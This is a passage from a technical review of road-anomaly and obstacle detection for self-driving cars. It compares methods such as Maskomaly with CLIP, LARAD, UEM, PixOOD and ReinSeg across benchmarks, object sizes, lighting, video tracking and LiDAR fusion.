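1. Maskomaly's formula turns the masks into a first anomaly map.
2. One query, the twentieth, regularly outlines the road. A program traces the edge of that mask and fills it in to make a road polygon. Any area inside the polygon that the road mask leaves out is a gap.
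3. The program cuts out each gap as a small picture, and CLIP compares it with 19 phrases such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If one phrase gets a confidence above 0.8, the gap counts as a known object.
4. Every other gap gets an anomaly score of 0.99, which replaces the first map's score there.

On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, these steps raise Maskomaly's AP from 17.2% to 67.4% and lower its FPR95 from 35.7% to 11.2%. On RoadAnomaly, where objects are often large or beside the road, AP rises by only two points.

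The polygon helps find an object only if the road mask leaves that object out. If the network labels a flat box "road", there is no gap for CLIP to check. An object that sticks up past the far edge of the road might also be missed, because it would make a notch in the road's outline instead of a hole, and filling the outline might not recover it.

Yan and Elger's method reuses the four queries that Maskomaly's developers chose using the labelled RoadAnomaly21 validation images, although Yan and Elger describe it as needing no out-of-distribution data. They report an AP of 92.8% on those same images.

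### How much the wording matters

When CLIP has only the 19 known classes to choose from, it can assign a high probability to one of them even if the object fits none. Suppose a picture of a crate has a similarity of 0.27 to "car" and 0.22 to each of the other 18 phrases. With $\tau=0.01$, "car" gets 89%, and the crate is treated as known. Adding the phrase "an unexpected object on the road", with a similarity of 0.26, lowers "car" to 67%, and the crate is treated as an anomaly.

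Yan and Elger tested this with a few such general phrases. AP rose from 67.4% to 75.0% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found but changed by less than 0.3 points on the other four validation sets. FPR95 stayed at 11.2% on Fishyscapes, so the phrases apparently corrected some rejected gaps without helping to find the hardest objects.

He and colleagues found a similar sensitivity. Replacing hand-written prompts with learned ones raised their AP from 64.0% to 69.7%. Neither team reports how much results vary across reasonable wordings, so it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from a lucky choice of prompt.

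Some phrases also don't quite match what the benchmarks test. A wrecked car may fit "something unusual in a driving scene" better than "a normal car", although it is still a car by the benchmarks' definition.

### LARAD

*LARAD* addresses a different weakness. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue that training on pasted COCO objects teaches a network to look for unfamiliar textures. Traffic cones and rubbish bins have familiar textures because they appear beside ordinary streets, but they are dangerous in the middle of a lane.

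They built a training set called Logic-6K by moving background objects in Cityscapes scenes onto the road. People then removed images with floating objects or wrong perspective, leaving more than 6,000. Some of the moved objects have the void label "static", so the method resembles training on void pixels, except that the objects are now in a car's path.

The system resizes each image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A mask transformer with a large vision transformer labels the known classes. It was initialized from DINOv2 weights, trained to segment road scenes, and then frozen. The system computes a heat map from its output by subtracting the highest class total at each pixel from one. A small trainable branch combines each patch's features with those of nearby patches. A new set of queries attends only to patches where the heat map is above 0.1 and outputs masks of the anomalies. The paper uses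 the word "reasoning", but the system does not include a language model.

If the frozen network labels a box "road" with a total above 0.9, the queries get no direct input from those patches. But replacing the heat map with one that lets the queries attend to every patch lowered AP on RoadAnomaly only from 94.1% to 93.3%. Removing the exchange between neighbouring patches lowered it to 92.3%.

The evidence that LARAD learns layout is weaker. AP on RoadAnomaly was 89.4% with pasted COCO objects alone, 92.1% after adding another set of road anomalies and 94.1% after adding Logic-6K. Mu and colleagues did not test whether 6,000 more images with unfamiliar objects would have helped as much. RoadAnomaly also doesn't separate misplaced roadside objects from other anomalies. A more direct test would compare the scores for the same cone on the pavement and in the lane.

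### Outlines without names

Segment Anything can turn a patchy score map into whole objects, but it needs prompts that indicate where those objects are. *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed S2M, which converts anomaly scores into box prompts for Segment Anything.

*Beyond Pixel Uncertainty* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2025) introduces DetSeg, which detects every object in the scene and discards the boxes that contain known classes. The remaining boxes can be used to remove false alarms from another method's anomaly map, or a segmentation model can turn them directly into masks, which avoids searching for a score threshold. DetSeg also matches boxes between video frames so that objects don't flicker in and out of the result. The paper reports that DetSeg cuts the FPR95 of earlier methods by up to 37.45%. The approach can only help with objects that the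 detector puts a box around.

Segment Anything's outlines may add very little without further training. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, gave the model RbA's score map as a prompt. AP rose from 85.4% to 85.9% on RoadAnomaly and fell from 70.8% to 70.5% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. When they trained its mask decoder using COCO outliers, the same prompt gave 92.3% and 73.0%.

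The full method also feeds the anomaly scores into the image features and uses a road mask to give less weight to detections off the road. It reached 92.5% and 76.1%. Most of the improvement on RoadAnomaly therefore comes from adapting Segment Anything to the task.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The table gives AP and FPR95 from each method's own paper. UEM appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025. The UEM row uses the version with ordinary classifiers in both parts, which did best on the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. The earlier 79.0% on Fishyscapes came from a version that models the known classes with Gaussians.

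| Method | Backbone | Outlier data | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Fishyscapes Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | ViT-L, from DINOv2 | COCO, other road anomalies and Logic-6K | 96.6% / 2.5% (test) | 90.6% / 0.07% (test) | 77.8% / 11.6% (split not stated) | 98.0% / 0.04% (split not stated) |
| UEM | DINOv2, base size | COCO | 95.6% / 4.7% (test) | 94.4% / 0.1% (test) | 72.8% / 2.6% (validation) | Not given |
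| VL-Anomaly | ResNet-50, with CLIP | COCO | 95.1% / 3.5% (split unclear) | 91.0% / 0.6% (split unclear) | 69.5% / 8.4% (validation) | 90.7% / 2.3% (validation) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Swin-B, with Segment Anything | COCO | 96.4% / 1.9% (probably validation) | 98.3% / 0.04% (probably validation) | 76.1% / 3.5% (probably validation) | Not given |
| Yan and Elger, with general phrases | Swin-L, with CLIP | None | 92.9% / 2.9% (validation) | 93.2% / 0.4% (validation) | 75.0% / 11.2% (validation) | 65.4% / 31.6% (validation) |

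Only LARAD and UEM can be compared directly, and only on the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. LARAD has the higher AP on RoadAnomaly21 and UEM on RoadObstacle21. LARAD's one-point lead on RoadAnomaly21 is weak evidence about layout, because LARAD also uses a larger encoder and more kinds of outlier data.

The choice of evaluation images can affect AP more than the choice of method. On RoadObstacle21, Yan and Elger report that plain MSP has an AP of 15.7% on the hidden test and 43.4% on the validation images. Zheng and colleagues list RbA at 98.2%, but its hidden-test result is 91.8%. This suggests that they used validation images for both RbA and their own method, so their method's 98.3% is not evidence that it beats UEM, which has 94.4%.

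Some published comparisons mix validation and test scores. The Fishyscapes table of Mu and colleagues lists RbA's validation score beside Mask2Anomaly's test score. It also lists 93.6% for PixOOD on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, but that figure may come from the separate Lost and Found track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, on which Vojíř and colleagues tested their method.

Older methods still perform close to the best of these. Mu and colleagues list UNO, from 2024, with an AP of 96.3% on RoadAnomaly21 and a lower FPR95 than LARAD (2.0% compared with 2.5%). They list *OoDDINO* with an AP of 94.5% on RoadObstacle21, the same as UEM.

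### Running time on a vehicle

All the published speeds come from desktop or data-centre graphics cards. Mu and colleagues took the times for RbA and S2M from other papers. The last column gives the distance a car travels at 50 km/h in the time each method takes.

| Method | Seconds per image | Graphics card | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 0.07 | RTX 4090 | 1.0 m |
| VL-Anomaly | 0.15 | RTX 3090 | 2.1 m |
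| RbA | 0.18 | A100 | 2.5 m |
| S2M | 0.28 | A5000 | 3.8 m |
| Zheng and colleagues, largest Segment Anything model | 0.37 | A100 | 5.1 m |

The GPUs differ, so LARAD's speed advantage is only partly due to its design, which does everything in one network and avoids running a second large model. Zheng and colleagues can reduce their time to 0.27 seconds by using the smallest Segment Anything model, but this lowers AP by about three points on both RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

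Yan and Elger call their method lightweight but give no running time. It needs a large segmentation network and then a CLIP comparison for every gap, so a cluttered road would probably take longer to process than an empty one. Mu and colleagues leave tests on Jetson Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots, to future work. Claims that these systems are ready for real-time use are premature until someone runs them on such hardware alongside everything else a car has to compute.

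### If the encoder has seen a sofa, is it still unknown?

CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on so many images that some almost certainly showed sofas. Whether a sofa still counts as an anomaly depends on whether "unknown" means missing from the list of labels or missing from the model's training data.

Yan and Elger follow earlier work in defining an anomaly as anything outside the 19 Cityscapes labels, so a sofa counts as one even if the encoder's pretraining data included sofas. This definition suits a car whose planning software receives only those 19 labels, because the sofa will get a wrong label that must be flagged. Under this definition, pretraining is a legitimate way to build a better detector, and the existing benchmarks remain valid.

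A developer could easily score well by giving CLIP a long list of names, such as "sofa", "deer" and "piano", and flagging whatever matches. That would be useful on a road, but a benchmark with 26 types of object would then mostly test whether the list included those 26. Its organisers would need to ask which names a system used and whether anyone chose them after looking at the test images. SegmentMeIfYouCan hides its labels but not its images, so developers could choose names this way.

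Vojíř and colleagues instead define out-of-distribution data as data not represented in the training set. If the training set includes pretraining data, sofas, elephants and pianos are in-distribution, and the benchmarks contain few truly unknown objects. The same objection applies to outlier training on COCO and to tests of image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

Vojíř and colleagues reject COCO outliers because choosing them assumes what anomalies will look like, which they think contradicts the meaning of "anomaly". Yet their method, PixOOD, relies on DINOv2, and objects such as sofas are not new to that model. Using DINOv2 does differ from training on COCO outliers, because DINOv2 was never taught that sofas are outliers, or even that they are sofas. It only learned features that happen to distinguish a sofa from a road.

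Pretraining may even have included the test photographs. The images in RoadAnomaly21 came from the web, as do large training sets, and an encoder can learn from images even when their labels are hidden. The staged scenes of RoadObstacle21 are less likely to have been included. Mu and colleagues list PixOOD with an AP of 68.9% on the web photographs and 88.9% on the staged scenes, which doesn't suggest that exposure to the test images is enough for a high score. But the two tracks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

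The papers on VL-Anomaly, the road-aware method and LARAD don't measure whether the test objects appeared in pretraining. To test whether the detectors depend on familiarity, researchers could build objects with shapes and materials that hardly occur in web images, then photograph them on the same roads, at the same sizes and distances, as ordinary boxes and chairs. A new photograph of a sofa wouldn't be enough, because a sofa is a familiar kind of object. If a detector did equally well on both groups, the claim that it finds objects of any kind would be more credible. If it did much worse on the unusual objects, its benchmark scores would apply only to common ones, though it could still be valuable because most things that fall off lorries are common.

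## Small, distant and rare objects on unfamiliar roads

A box that has fallen off a lorry is a common kind of object, but a car may have to recognize it from so far away that it covers only a few dozen pixels. Most objects in the published tests are larger or closer, so the overall scores are a poorer measure of performance on such distant objects than they appear to be.

### A box at stopping distance

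An object's height in the image, $h$, depends on its real height $H$, its distance $Z$ and the camera's focal length $f$ in pixels. The distance $d$ that a car needs to stop depends on its speed $v$, the reaction time $t$ and the braking deceleration $a$:

$$h=\frac{fH}{Z},\qquad d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the focal length is 2,200 pixels, the car takes one second to react and it brakes at 6.5 m/s². The table shows how large a 20 cm high box looks from the point where the car must start to react. The last column uses a feature map at one-eighth resolution, where each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels.

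| Speed | Stopping distance | Height in the image | Height in the feature map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 29 m | 15 pixels | 1.9 cells |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 7 pixels | 0.9 cells |
| 120 km/h | 119 m | 4 pixels | 0.5 cells |

If the box is as wide as it is high, it covers about 54 pixels at 60 m, less than one cell. If it is centred on the corner where four cells meet, it fills about a fifth of each, and the rest is road. Networks can combine coarse maps with finer ones, so they may still detect the box, but only from these few pixels.

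The average obstacle in RoadObstacle21 is much larger. Chan and colleagues report that it fills 0.10% of the image, or about 2,100 pixels at Cityscapes resolution. The 20 cm box would cover that many pixels from about 10 m away. The standard deviation is 0.25%, more than twice the average, so a few large objects probably raise the average and many obstacles are smaller. In RoadAnomaly21, the average connected patch of anomalous pixels fills 4.12% of the image.

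### Results by object size

Chan and colleagues sorted the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 into eight groups by size, from 18 to 77,435 pixels. The detectors covered larger obstacles better and didn't mark a single pixel of many small ones. SynBoost and maximized entropy did considerably better than the methods adapted from image classification, but also had trouble with small obstacles.

More recent figures come from ISSU, the benchmark of Indian road scenes. In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues divide its anomalies into four size groups, separated at the areas of squares about 16, 48 and 112 pixels wide. They ignore anything smaller than 7 by 7 pixels, so the box at 60 m would only just count. The table gives the component F1 of three detectors trained on Indian streets. The two mask methods, RbA and EAM, were also trained on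 outliers, while PixOOD was not.

| Component F1 | Under 16 pixels wide | 16 to 48 | 48 to 112 | Over 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA, still images | 11.9% | 32.7% | 71.4% | 69.9% |
| EAM, still images | 17.2% | 39.7% | 73.7% | 68.2% |
| PixOOD, still images | 22.4% | 43.6% | 51.2% | 20.3% |
| RbA, video | 6.5% | 20.5% | 49.3% | 39.8% |
| EAM, video | 17.9% | 29.1% | 60.0% | 47.9% |
| PixOOD, video | 14.6% | 44.3% | 63.1% | 9.1% |

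On the still images, the two mask methods lose the most on small objects, possibly because the mask for "road" covers the whole object. RbA's score falls by about 60 points between the third group and the smallest, and PixOOD's by 29. On very large objects, by contrast, PixOOD often fails to cover the whole object.

PixOOD's lead on small objects may come with many false patches that the table does not show. Its overall component F1 is only 2.3% on the daytime still images and 0.7% in poor light. If every false patch counted in one of the size groups, the overall score would lie between the lowest and highest group scores. The scores by size must therefore leave out most of PixOOD's false patches.

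The LiDAR guided Small Obstacle dataset has even smaller objects, which fill 0.03% of the image on average. Chan and colleagues tested eight detectors on its 491 test images from India, using only the camera pictures:

| Detector | AP | FPR95 | Obstacles found, of 1,203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.7% | 57.1% | 7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.4% | 45.5% | 164 |
| Maximized entropy | 4.9% | 63.1% | 44 |
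| SynBoost | 12.5% | 62.8% | 194 |

These counts use the most lenient component threshold, 0.25. The paper's text gives SynBoost's misses as 1,100, which would leave 103 obstacles found, but its table lists 1,009 misses. Maximized entropy, which has an AP of 85.1% on RoadObstacle21, finds fewer than one obstacle in 25 here, so training on outliers did not make it reliable on small objects. Many of the pictures are also dark or blurred, so size is only part of the reason. The pictures are deliberately difficult, to test systems that also use LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses.

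The review by Shoeb and colleagues reports component F1, which counts a small obstacle as much as a large one, but doesn't break its results down by size. On RoadObstacle21, RbA has the highest AP (95.1%) but a component F1 of 57.4%, and UEM has an AP of 94.4% but a component F1 of 43.3%. The highest component F1 is 78.4%, from LR, a detector that uses Segment Anything features. The review describes current benchmarks as saturated, which is fair for AP but not for the detection of individual obstacles.

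LR also shows the risk of reasoning about whole segments. On Lost and Found it has the best component F1 in the review (72.6%) but an FPR95 of 100%. Shoeb and colleagues note that Segment Anything produces no mask for an object that has no prompt. If more than 5% of the obstacle pixels have no mask, no useful threshold can reach 95% recall.

The review's comparison of MaxLogit and outlier training on a DINOv2 network also includes component F1:

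| Component F1 | RoadObstacle21 | Lost and Found (road only) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 15.0% | 30.4% |
| MaxLogit | 21.9% | 41.3% |
| Maximized entropy, COCO outliers | 38.9% | 58.8% |

MaxLogit has a higher component F1 than softmax entropy on both datasets, even though the two have the same AP on RoadObstacle21. Outlier training adds another 17 points on each dataset. Even so, a component F1 of 38.9% means that the detector misses many obstacles, raises many false alarms, or both.

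### Resolution, small patches and the road area

A higher resolution gives a distant object more pixels. With twice the focal length, the box at 60 m would be 15 pixels high instead of 7, but the field of view would be narrower. Cropping the middle of an image and enlarging it spreads the box over more cells of the feature map without adding detail, but this can still help if the network would otherwise shrink the image. LARAD, for example, resizes every image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which would halve the width of a Cityscapes image and make the box less than 4 pixels wide. These gains follow from geometry, but the size comparisons above don't vary the resolution while keeping the network the same, so they can't show how many more objects a detector would find.

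By default, the obstacle track deletes predicted patches under 50 pixels, and the 20 cm box falls below that limit at about 62 m. Shoeb and colleagues object that this loses one of segmentation's main advantages, the ability to detect small objects, and hides scattered false alarms.

The results of Chan and colleagues support the second objection more than the first. Without the filter, no detector found more than four additional obstacles at a component threshold of 0.5. Road inpainting found four more, but its false patches rose from 586 to 4,789. Maximized entropy found no more, and its false patches rose from 158 to 758. However, the detectors of 2021 made few correct small detections for the filter to remove, and the filter would penalize a detector that could outline tiny objects well.

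Limiting the search to the road removes a much larger source of error. On the still images of ISSU, PixOOD's false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is 39.4% over the whole scene and 4.3% on the road alone. Its AP rises from 20.3% to 93.1%. AP rises partly because there are fewer normal pixels, but FPR95 doesn't depend on their number, so PixOOD must make most of its errors outside the road. The FPR95 of RbA, which is trained on outliers, falls less, from 3.9% to 1.7%.

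In a car, another network usually has to find the road first. Shoeb and colleagues point out that this reduces the task to separating foreground from background, but they leave open whether this approach is more efficient than a single network that also detects unknown objects. The road estimate may also exclude some obstacles, as it did with road inpainting.

### Objects that a car hardly ever meets

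Size and rarity are different problems. A sofa across the lane 15 m ahead is a rare object that looks large in the image, and pedestrians are common even though they look small at 150 m. AP reflects how few pixels in the test images are anomalous, not how rarely a car meets such objects.

RoadAnomaly21 has 26 types of object and RoadObstacle21 has 31. If a detector found every object of all 31 types, and those types were a random sample of everything that might lie on a road, we could be 95% confident that it would miss no more than about 9% of all types. With 26 types, the limit is about 11%. More photographs of the same types would not lower these limits, because they would not test the detector on any new types.

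Even this weak guarantee doesn't hold, because the object types are not a random sample. For the obstacle track, Chan and colleagues chose from objects they had available that could reasonably appear on a street, and they call the set of possible anomalies boundless. The benchmarks can usefully show that a detector fails on ordinary things such as toys or tree stumps, but not that it will find an object no one thought of placing on the road.

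Rarity also lowers the acceptable rate of false alarms. Suppose a car meets an unknown obstacle once in a million kilometres, drives at 50 km/h and checks ten images a second. It would process about 720 million images for every obstacle. Even one false alarm per million images would mean about 720 false alarms for each real obstacle.

Current detectors are far from that rate. Maximized entropy produces 158 false patches in the 327 images of RoadObstacle21, or about one for every two images. At ten images a second, that would be nearly five false patches a second. Many would come from the same crack or puddle in successive images, so there would be fewer separate false alarms.

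Auto-rickshaws and banners fit none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, but Laskar and colleagues label them as void in ISSU, rather than as anomalies, because they are common on Indian roads. This makes the anomalies more like truly unexpected objects, but it also means the benchmark doesn't test how a network trained in Europe handles an auto-rickshaw, one of the first unknown objects it would encounter in India.

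### A new country and a new camera

ISSU's design helps separate the effect of unknown objects from that of domain shift. Laskar and colleagues trained detectors on either 3,436 Indian images or Cityscapes, and tested both versions on the same roads. The 980 still test images come from the same sources as the Indian training images. The video test set has 1,140 labelled frames from a consumer dashcam with lower image quality. Anomalies include tyres, water tanks, animals, piles of sand and deep potholes, all on the road or within two metres of it.

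| AP / FPR95 | Still images, trained in India | Still images, trained on Cityscapes | Video, trained in India | Video, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole scene** | | | | |
| RbA, with outliers | 79.1% / 3.9% | 56.4% / 80.7% | 37.7% / 29.4% | 24.6% / 91.6% |
| UNO, with outliers | 71.4% / 3.0% | 55.5% / 92.9% | 30.4% / 89.7% | 37.2% / 92.4% |
| PixOOD | 20.3% / 39.4% | 11.4% / 73.7% | 6.2% / 56.5% | 4.8% / 80.7% |
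| **Road only** | | | | |
| RbA, with outliers | 95.8% / 1.7% | 76.1% / 68.9% | 57.2% / 33.7% | 37.9% / 87.9% |
| UNO, with outliers | 94.0% / 1.2% | 66.3% / 90.8% | 56.1% / 92.3% | 49.1% / 90.5% |
| PixOOD | 93.1% / 4.3% | 92.3% / 5.1% | 83.1% / 10.1% | 84.3% / 10.8% |

On the still images, training on Cityscapes instead of Indian streets raises RbA's FPR95 from 3.9% to 80.7%. The mask methods still find most of the anomalies. At a false-positive rate of 5%, UNO catches 79.1% of the anomalous pixels after training on Cityscapes, compared with 96.9% after training on Indian streets. But catching 95% of the anomalous pixels requires a threshold so low that it also flags most of the normal scene as anomalous.

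When evaluation is limited to the road, training on Cityscapes instead of Indian streets hardly affects PixOOD. Its AP is 8 to 10 points lower on the dashcam videos than on the still images, while the other two methods lose 17 to 39 points. PixOOD's frozen DINOv2 features may explain why its AP drops less. On a road unlike those in the training data, PixOOD would be the best choice of the three if something else limits the search to the road.

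Laskar and colleagues report that every method did worse after training on Cityscapes than on Indian data, but their table contains an exception. On the whole scene in the video set, UNO's AP is higher after training on Cityscapes (37.2%) than on Indian data (30.4%). They attribute the weaker results on video to the camera, which is plausible, but the two test sets also show different roads and objects. Filming the same scenes with both cameras would separate these causes.

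### Night, rain and reflections

Poor light mostly affects the anomalies that are hardest to find. On ISSU's still images, the AP of RbA with outlier training falls only from 79.6% in daylight to 75.4% in low light, which includes night, rain, fog and dawn, but its FPR95 rises from 3.4% to 74.4%. Evaluated over the whole scene, PixOOD does much worse, with AP falling from 34.2% in daylight to 5.6% in low light.

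Chan and colleagues also split their obstacle images by road surface and tested the extra images of night and snow that they had left out of the main results:

| AP | Gravel | Dark asphalt with leaves | Motorway | Sun on a wet road | Night | Snowstorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 39.5% | 69.3% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| SynBoost | 84.7% | 89.3% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 14.5% | 46.4% |
| Road inpainting | 88.4% | 77.0% | 83.1% | 29.4% | 51.2% | 55.3% |
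| Maximized entropy | 98.6% | 96.9% | 64.3% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 30.5% |

A method can score well on an unfamiliar surface. Maximized entropy reaches 98.6% on gravel, although it learned its known classes from city streets. Sunlight reflected off a wet road is much harder for all four methods, perhaps because bright patches with sharp edges look like objects. Each column covers only a few dozen images, with different obstacles at different distances, so the surface may not be the only reason for a low score.

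The ranking also changes with the conditions. Maximized entropy leads on gravel and leaves, while road inpainting leads on the motorway, at night and in the snowstorm. The overall score on RoadObstacle21 therefore depends on how many images the team took in each condition. The largest group, with 72 of the 327 images, shows a wet road in the sun.

### Following an object through a video

A car's camera records an obstacle many times as the car approaches. At 80 km/h and 25 frames a second, the car moves 0.9 m between frames, so the camera records about 22 frames as the car goes from 80 m to 60 m away. A detector that misses the obstacle in one frame can still find it in a later one, and a system can ignore alarms that last for only one frame. Waiting for five frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels 4.4 m.

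This works best on errors that appear in only some frames. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a detector that labels a distant box as road in one frame will probably do so in the next. A crack that looks like an object may also cause a false alarm in every frame.

*A Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Tracking*, a challenge maintained by the Technical University of Berlin, tests whether a system can follow unknown objects. Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS) has 20 videos of a vehicle approaching objects of 13 types, such as bags, umbrellas and scooters. Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences (WOS) has 44 videos and adds moving objects, mostly dogs, balls, skateboards and bags. Both have labels for every eighth frame. The main tracking score is multiple object tracking accuracy:

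$$\text{MOTA}=1-\frac{\text{missed objects}+\text{false detections}+\text{identity switches}}{\text{true objects}}$$

The counts cover all labelled frames. An identity switch occurs when the system mistakes an object it was already following for a different one. The score is 1 for perfect tracking and negative if errors outnumber objects.

| Method | SOS: AP / FPR95 | SOS: MOTA | WOS: AP / FPR95 | WOS: MOTA |
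|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO-SAM2 | 90.2% / 0.18% | 0.44 | 88.1% / 0.22% | 0.37 |
| PixOOD | 93.3% / 0.24% | 0.40 | 96.8% / 0.29% | 0.00 |
| RbA | 89.5% / 0.33% | 0.36 | 93.8% / 0.81% | 0.23 |
| DaCUP | 93.6% / 0.17% | −1.34 | 83.1% / 3.77% | −2.26 |

DaCUP, a reconstruction method, has the highest AP of the four on SOS and by far the worst tracking score. Its MOTA of −1.34 means 2.34 errors for every true object. Its FPR95 is 0.17%, so its false detections probably cover few pixels, but each one counts as a full error in MOTA. A high pixel score is therefore not a reliable sign that a system can track objects.

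The table doesn't show how much video improves detection, because it doesn't include results for the same detector with and without earlier frames. The SOS videos start only 20 m from the object. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car could stop within that distance only at speeds below about 40 km/h. At 20 m the 20 cm box is 22 pixels high, three times its height at 60 m.

### Adding LiDAR to the cameras

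LiDAR measures the distance to every point it records, so it can detect an object that stands up from the road even when the object's colour matches the asphalt. But LiDAR also has trouble with small, distant objects. Laser beams 0.2° apart are 21 cm apart at 60 m, so a box 20 cm high may reflect only one of them or none.

Unknown objects produce few points in Spotting the Unexpected (STU), a dataset of real roads. Its validation set has 1,960 scans with almost 194 million graded points, of which 87,499 are anomalous. That is about 45 points per scan, or one in every 2,200 graded points.

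Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, combine these scans with pictures from eight cameras. Their starting point is LIDO, a detector that scores each LiDAR point by comparing its features with those of known classes. The new system divides the ground into cells 25 cm wide. Each cell that contains LiDAR points searches all eight pictures for relevant information, without being given the positions of the cameras. The system then adds a correction $\Delta f$ to each point's LiDAR features $f$ and limits its size:

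$$\|\Delta f\|\le 0.10\,\|f\|$$

The limit keeps the features close to those that LIDO's scoring was built for. Without it, AP falls from 35.7% to 18.4% and FPR95 rises from 10.6% to 77.8%.

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIDO | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| LIDO adapted to the STU training scans | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| With the extra trainable layers but no pictures | 33.0% | 11.6% |
| Full system with pictures | 35.7% | 10.6% |

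In Zhang and colleagues' figures, more than half of the 5.7-point gain in AP over the adapted version of LIDO appears with the extra layers alone. The pictures, which they credit with the gain, add 2.7 points. Most of the drop in false alarms comes from adapting LIDO to the new scans. That adaptation uses camera pictures during training, but the adapted version scores points without them. The small contribution of the pictures also helps explain why the system still performs well when cameras fail. Even when all eight pictures are black, its AP stays at least six points above the original LIDO's.

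At 95% recall, the full system still flags 20.55 million normal points as anomalous. On average, each scan has about 10,500 of these false alarms and about 42 correctly detected anomalous points. The system processes almost 22 scans a second on a desktop graphics card, so speed is less of an obstacle than accuracy.

AnoVox, a 2024 benchmark for detecting anomalies with several kinds of sensor, uses simulated traffic, which makes detailed labels easier to obtain. Laskar and colleagues caution that simulated images differ from real ones, so a test on them mixes the effects of unknown objects and domain shift. The STU results come from real roads, but Zhang and colleagues evaluate only points between 2.5 and 50 m away, and a car travelling at 80 km/h would have to react to the box at 60 m. The gains in AP are 6.0 points at 2.5 to 10 m and 6.3 points at 10 to 20 m.
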